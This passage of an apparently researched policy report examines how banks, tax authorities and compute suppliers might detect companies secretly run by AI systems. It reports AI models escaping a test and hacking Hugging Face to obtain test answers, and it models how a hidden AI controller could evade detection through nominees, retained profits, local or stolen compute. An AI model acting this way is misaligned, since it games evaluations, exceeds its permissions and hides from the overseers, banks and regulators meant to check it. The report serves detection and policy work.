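| Typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
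| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Detection based on behaviour alone was nearly perfect on familiar tasks but much less reliable on new ones. Some of the errors may have come from mistaking one agent for another, which would matter less to a bank. In a separate trial, the free bot-management tool from Cloudflare, a large internet services company, did worse, fully blocking only one of the seven agents. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents come to behave more like people.

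Despite its perfect score, the classifier could still raise many false alarms at a real bank, because the test set contained only about 109 human sessions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2.7% of human sessions would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 109 of them (0.973¹⁰⁹). The result is therefore consistent with a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would be far too high for a search through millions of companies.

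These detectors also don't measure whether an AI controls the company. Choudhary and colleagues stress that their signal comes from the browser-automation software and is not evidence of an AI's reasoning. A human owner who delegates the bookkeeping to an agent could set off the detector, while a director who personally types in each payment on an AI's instructions would not.

### Agents already in bank accounts

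Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major American banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts, generally because the customer had given the agent a password. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent's login breaks their guidelines even when the customer agrees to it. Mills's sources said many banks can't tell whether the customer directed what the agent did. One executive also said it was hard to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had gained access by itself.

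Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, according to the same sources, though its spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Bank of America and Citi, like JPMorgan, are restricting outside agents. Blocking could hinder a hidden AI controller that used the account directly, and might force it to rely on a person for each payment. But the bank would probably assume that another customer had shared a password, and would have no particular reason to ask who ran the company.

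Most banks let agents read account data but not move money, or are moving towards doing so. Executives also told Mills that they would have to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. If they do, an agent's presence in an account would be even weaker evidence of who controls the company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI attack was conspicuous enough for the victim to recognise that the attacker was AI. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions and described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* says Hugging Face could tell because of the attack's massive scale and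 the kinds of decisions the models made. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

A quiet company would give its bank far less to notice. At 200 payments a month, it would take about seven years to make 17,000. More importantly, every action Hugging Face was looking at was part of a break-in, so it had reason to investigate whether the attacker was a person or a machine. A bank has no such reason when a customer pays a supplier.

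OpenAI's experience also suggests that people can miss large-scale activity if they aren't looking for it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Axios reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI was presumably much better placed to observe its own agents than a bank would be to observe an AI controlling a customer.

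### Searching for 500 companies among 5.5 million

Hidden AI controllers would be rare, so even a good test for them would produce mostly false alarms. Nobody knows how many there are or how accurate a test would be, so the numbers in the following example are invented, except for 5.5 million, which is about the number of companies on the British register.

If 500 of the 5.5 million companies had a hidden AI controller, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 450 companies correctly and 54,995 wrongly. Only about 1 in 123 flagged companies would have a hidden AI controller. If ordinary companies automate more of their work, the test might wrongly flag 10% of them.

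| | 1% of other companies flagged | 10% of other companies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI controllers found | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms | About 55,000 | About 550,000 |
| Real cases among flagged companies | 1 in 123 | About 1 in 1,220 |

The test performs worse in the second case because ordinary companies have come to resemble those with hidden AI controllers, though it is no worse at recognising the hidden controllers themselves. For half of the flagged companies to be real cases, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 12,000 ordinary companies. Neither study of browsing agents was large enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

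Banks might be able to afford to review the alerts. In Liminal's survey, 53% of respondents spent an hour or more on each alert. At one hour each, the 55,445 flagged companies in the first case would occupy about 31 full-time analysts for a year, spread across all the banks in the country. The second case would need ten times as many. AI may reduce these numbers, since *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a bank in Omaha says agents have halved the time it takes to research an alert.

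The greater difficulty is that the analysts might learn little in that hour. With a suspected money mule, they can look for a victim or trace the money to a known fraud, but with a suspected AI controller they would typically find a verified owner, ordinary invoices and a director who says he runs the company. Their review would narrow the list of flagged companies only if they had evidence that the test had not already used.

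### Combining weak signals

A bank might not have to rely on a single test. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single indicator identifies money mules, but a combination of small anomalies often does. *FP-Agent* also gives some support for combining evidence. Browser details were mediocre evidence by themselves, but adding them to behaviour made the classifier much more reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

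In the invented example, five weak signals could in principle be enough. Suppose each appears in 90% of companies with a hidden AI controller and in 10% of the others. A bank that flagged only companies with all five signals would find 59% of the hidden controllers (0.9⁵), or about 295. It would wrongly flag 1 in 100,000 of the other companies (0.1⁵), or about 55, so about 84% of the flagged companies would be real cases.

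This calculation requires the signals to be independent within each group. Among human-run companies, a company active at night must be no more likely than any other to answer questions instantly or write uniform messages. The same must hold among companies with a hidden AI controller. The signals are useful because AI control causes them, so across all companies they will still occur together more often than by chance.

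Automation by ordinary companies would break this condition. A human owner who gives an AI agent the bookkeeping, customer service and bank login could produce all five signals. If only 1% of human-run companies did this, they would add about 55,000 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real cases would fall from 84% to about 0.5%. Adding a sixth or seventh signal of automation would hardly help, because these companies would probably show those too.

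In experiments on browsing agents, Choudhary and colleagues found that they could remove one of their most useful measurements and still catch every agent, because other measurements carried the same information. This overlap keeps a detector working if one measurement fails, but a bank that counted each measurement as separate evidence would become much too confident.

A better combination would use evidence with different causes. Session behaviour could suggest that software operates the account, and an interview could show that the director can't explain the company's recent decisions. The final destination of the company's money could be another largely separate clue. An honest owner who uses an agent for bookkeeping would trigger the session signal but should pass the interview. However, interviews are too expensive for 55,000 companies, and a well-prepared nominee might also pass.

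Banks could also combine what they know about different companies. In Project Hertha, information from the whole payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts. It helped most against complex schemes that used many accounts at different banks. An AI that controlled thirty companies might use such a scheme.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks share customer data to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to use it, according to FinCEN, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned it in the 2025 fiscal year, a little over 1% of the total. A bank that suspected only that an AI was running a lawful business would have no clear basis for using Section 314(b).

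## Whether profits and computing bills would lead to the AI

An AI system has no personal expenses, so investigators won't find one by tracing a company's money to what its owner buys. They might still notice that the profits never reach a person, which would be unusual. They might also trace the AI's compute (processing power), which it needs for as long as it runs and which somebody usually has to supply.

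### Owners by benefit

The Tax Justice Network has long wanted the definition of beneficial ownership to cover people who benefit from a company, as well as those who own or control it. Its case for applying this definition to AI-run companies assumes that people will keep setting up such companies for their own gain.

Colombia already uses a definition of this kind. According to the World Bank's *Beneficial Ownership Guide Colombia 2024*, a person is a beneficial owner of a Colombian company if they hold at least 5% of its capital or votes, or benefit from at least 5% of its assets, yields or profits. A 2016 law had set the threshold at 25%, and a 2019 law lowered it, according to a presentation published by Fasecolda, the Colombian insurers' federation. The EU regulation also counts rights to profits, but only at 25% or more. Someone entitled to 10% of the profits, with no votes and no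 influence, would therefore be a beneficial owner in Colombia but not in the EU.

A passport identifies a shareholder but doesn't show who receives the money. The Tax Justice Network therefore expects that registers may need details of a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. Colombia collects a little of this information. According to BDO's *Colombia reminder to update the UBO tax registry*, a notice from an accounting network, a company must report each owner's percentage of the profits. It supplies that percentage itself and could leave out the person who actually profits. But Colombia defines beneficial ownership in its tax law, and a tax authority is better placed than most registrars to compare a filing with the income people declare.

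The benefit test works well for finding a human who profits from a company without owning or controlling it. Suppose Ana asks an open-source AI to make money and never gives it another instruction. The AI forms a company with a nominee as its shareholder. The company makes 300,000 a year before tax and spends 120,000 on Ana's rent, holidays and savings. She owns no shares and has no say in the company, so the usual tests would probably miss her. But she receives 40% of the profit, eight times the Colombian threshold. An investigator with the payment records could find her like any hidden owner, and she could tell them about the AI.

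If the AI keeps the profits in the company or spends them on compute, the test identifies nobody, provided the register records what people actually receive. If the register records what people are entitled to, the test identifies the nominee, who as sole shareholder is entitled to the profits even if the company never pays a dividend. Counting every payment to a person as a benefit would not solve the problem, because the nominee's fee and the earnings of several contractors might each exceed 5% of the profit.

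A company's failure to find an owner could still serve as a warning if officials learned of it. In Colombia they might not, because, according to BDO, a company that finds no owner under the other criteria must name its legal representative or most senior manager. The EU has a similar fallback, but also requires the company to state that it found no owner.

A tax authority could compile its own list of companies that have made profits for several years without any person receiving a share, rather than wait for companies to identify themselves. The list would include charities and many firms that reinvest everything they earn. It would also include subsidiaries, unless the authority traced their dividends through the parent company. A company's presence on the list would therefore justify some questions, but it would not show that an AI was in control.

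### A year of accounts

Suppose a company with a hidden AI controller takes in 1,000,000 in a year. The table compares it with two other invented companies of the same size. One is a front for a hidden human owner, and the other is a fast-growing start-up that its founder runs openly. All three pay the same tax, to keep the comparison simple.

| | Hidden AI controller | Front for a human | Start-up |
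|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Contractors | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Nominee's fee or founder's salary | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Tax | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Compute | 250,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Payments that reach a hidden owner | 0 | 390,000 | 0 |
| Retained | 200,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

The company that fronts for a human looks different within the first year, because 390,000 leaves it for somebody with no visible role in the company. The money may pass through other companies first, but it eventually pays for something a person uses.

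A start-up that sells AI services could easily spend a quarter of its revenue on compute, pay its founder little and keep the rest for expansion. The AI's company has identical accounts, so a bank would have no reason to treat the two differently based on these figures.

The start-up and the AI's company begin to differ when the start-up's founder takes money out through a higher salary, a dividend or a sale of shares. The money from a share sale may never pass through the company's bank account, but the sale changes the list of shareholders. If the start-up raises money, its investors will also want to know who makes the decisions. The AI's company could go on as before. After five such years it would have retained 1,000,000, and the nominee who owns all of it on paper would still be getting 30,000 a year.

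Tax inspectors could look for an owner who lives on far less than her apparent wealth would allow. This is the reverse of the usual lifestyle check, in which they look for people who spend more than they declare. Many tax authorities already hold the shareholder lists, company accounts and income tax returns they could use for this.

The search would also turn up thrifty founders, since honest owners have no deadline for taking money out of a company. A hidden human owner might also leave the money in the company until retirement. The search would miss an AI that spent all its profits on compute each year, because its company would never build up large reserves. If a founder had kept the shares but handed all decisions to an AI, the company might pay the founder dividends every year, and its accounts would look normal.

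The 250,000 for compute is the most arbitrary figure in the example. Running a small translation agency with a commercial AI model might cost only a few thousand a year. A much larger bill could mean that the agency's AI was buying compute for its own purposes, or that the agency translated many documents by machine. The bank can't tell which, because it sees only the total. The supplier is the most likely to know what the company used the compute for.

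### What suppliers can see

Arbel and colleagues based their A-corp proposal on the fact that an AI agent needs processing power whatever its goal. For an investigator, this means a hidden AI controller probably has at least one supplier it can't do without.

The two main kinds of supplier know different things about their customers. A cloud provider, which rents out processors, knows who opened the account, how they pay, and how many processors they use and when, but it doesn't normally read what customers run on them. A company that sells access to its own AI model receives the text of every request and produces every reply, though it may have agreed with some business customers not to keep the requests or replies.

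Those texts would be much better evidence of who runs a company than anything a bank holds. The bank might see a payment of 8,000 to a printer, while the AI company might have the exchange in which its model compared three printers, chose one and wrote to the director telling her to pay. If such decisions continued for months without any message from a human, it would be reasonable to suspect that no human was in charge. This would not be proof, because an owner could be giving instructions by phone or through other software, where the AI company would not see them.

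### What the law makes suppliers check

American law requires banks, but not cloud providers, to identify all their customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) came closest to changing this in January 2024, when it proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts. The providers' foreign resellers would have had to run the checks too. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the proposal to KYC requirements in other industries, which help firms deal with risks such as fraud, theft and the facilitation of terrorism.

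Cloud companies objected to the cost. Some commenters also warned that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the US to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The law firm expected a final rule anyway, but none appears to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025. The rule covered only foreign customers, so it would have done little about an AI secretly controlling an American company.

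Another attempt was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips and some AI models worldwide. One provision, quoted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, made it a red flag for a cloud provider to help train a controlled model for a company based outside a list of approved countries. The government never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 formally rescinded most of it, including the category of controlled models that the red flag depended on.

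Some narrower checks exist. In January 2026 BIS conditionally relaxed its review of licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the recipient of the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The exporter must send BIS a description of those procedures and a list of intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

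The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Such rentals had been legal because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

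Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries are also covered. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

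"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The AI's company in the example would need far fewer. If an H100 cost 2.50 an hour to rent, 250,000 would pay for about 11 running for a year.

Size aside, the rule makes suppliers ask where a customer's ultimate parent is based, not who makes the customer's decisions. The search for an owner can stop at a company without reaching a human. If an AI secretly ran a British company with a British shareholder, the supplier could correctly establish where the parent was based and have no reason to enquire further.

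### What AI companies have found in their records

AI companies also examine how customers use their models, which has exposed connections that customers had hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, was reselling access to American models through a shell company that did not disclose its parent and had no obvious links to it. The shell offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had probably set up the service to collect users' exchanges with the American models and train its own models on them.

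Anthropic competes with MiniMax and gives few details of how it connected the two companies, so an outsider can't judge how strong the evidence is. But if Anthropic is right, it found a hidden parent that the shell's disclosures would not have revealed. A data centre would have difficulty applying the November rule to such a customer, since the rule depends on knowing the customer's ultimate parent.

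In another of Anthropic's cases, people ran the business but hid the role of AI in it. A Chinese studio operated more than 20 dating apps on which most of the supposed singles were Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people talking to them. The studio instructed the personas never to admit they were automated. It also hired people for whatever Claude could not do, such as live video calls, and mixed their profiles in with the AI profiles.

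The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic, no single conversation showed the deception or how the apps made money. The scheme became clear only from many accounts taken together. The same would probably be true of a company with a hidden AI controller, since a single request might be to chase an invoice or draft a contract.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between how an organisation presents itself and who promotes it. OpenAI banned a group of accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel.

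Anthropic checks some customers' identities, but only after its systems detect possible abuse, such as reselling or use from a country it doesn't serve. It bans accounts that fail the check. A lawful company in a permitted country would normally not trigger one. If Anthropic did ask for identification, the company could present the same real person who had satisfied the registrar and the bank.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. These figures show that an AI company can act against accounts on a huge scale, but not how many it missed. They also provide little evidence about hidden AI controllers, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking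 its rules and an AI-run translation agency may not break any.

The main limit on using these records is that an AI supplier that noticed its model running a lawful business would have no obvious reason to tell a bank or a registrar. AI companies look for misuse, and the people they catch were stealing data, deceiving customers or evading restrictions. Anthropic shares some of its findings with the authorities and other companies. Searching every customer's exchanges for signs of AI control would also intrude on many businesses, and would produce false alarms wherever an owner had automated a lot of the work.

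A supplier may also see only part of what a customer does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that people who misuse AI seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use several models. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies to its hired staff, and a third model to make pictures. If a hidden AI controller planned with one company's model and wrote its emails with another's, neither supplier would have the whole record.

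Resellers make this worse. Anthropic says that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Anthropic could read the requests, but the accounts were in false names, and the customers who wrote the requests had no accounts with Anthropic.

### Computing without a supplier

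An AI that ran on the company's own computers would leave fewer records. The company would have to buy the hardware, and the seller and the bank would see that purchase. After that, the company would pay for electricity, maintenance and perhaps rent, but no supplier would have an ongoing record of what the machines did. This requires a model that the company can download. If the AI depended on a model available only through its developer, the developer would still have records of its use.

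A supplier can do little to stop a system that no longer depends on its service, as a case from Mali shows. A subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic found this in its records and banned the account. The ban ended the subscriber's work with Claude, but the platform kept running because it used local models on local computers.

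Misused hardware or accounts do leave records, but the records identify somebody else. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a victim's API key, the code that gives software access to a model, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner. An AI using stolen access would be equally hard to identify from the supplier's customer file, and the financial accounts of the company it controlled would show no payment for compute.

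Stealing compute would let the AI avoid leaving a payment trail, but the victim may notice an unexplained bill and complain, which could lead to an investigation. A hidden AI controller that pays for its compute gives nobody that reason to look for it.

It would also leave the company with more money to account for. Without the 250,000 for compute, the company in the example would make 550,000 a year before tax instead of 300,000. At the same tax rate of one third, it would keep about 367,000 a year instead of 200,000. Unless the AI spent the money on something else, the company would accumulate more than 1.8 million in five years while its supposed owner lived on 30,000 a year.
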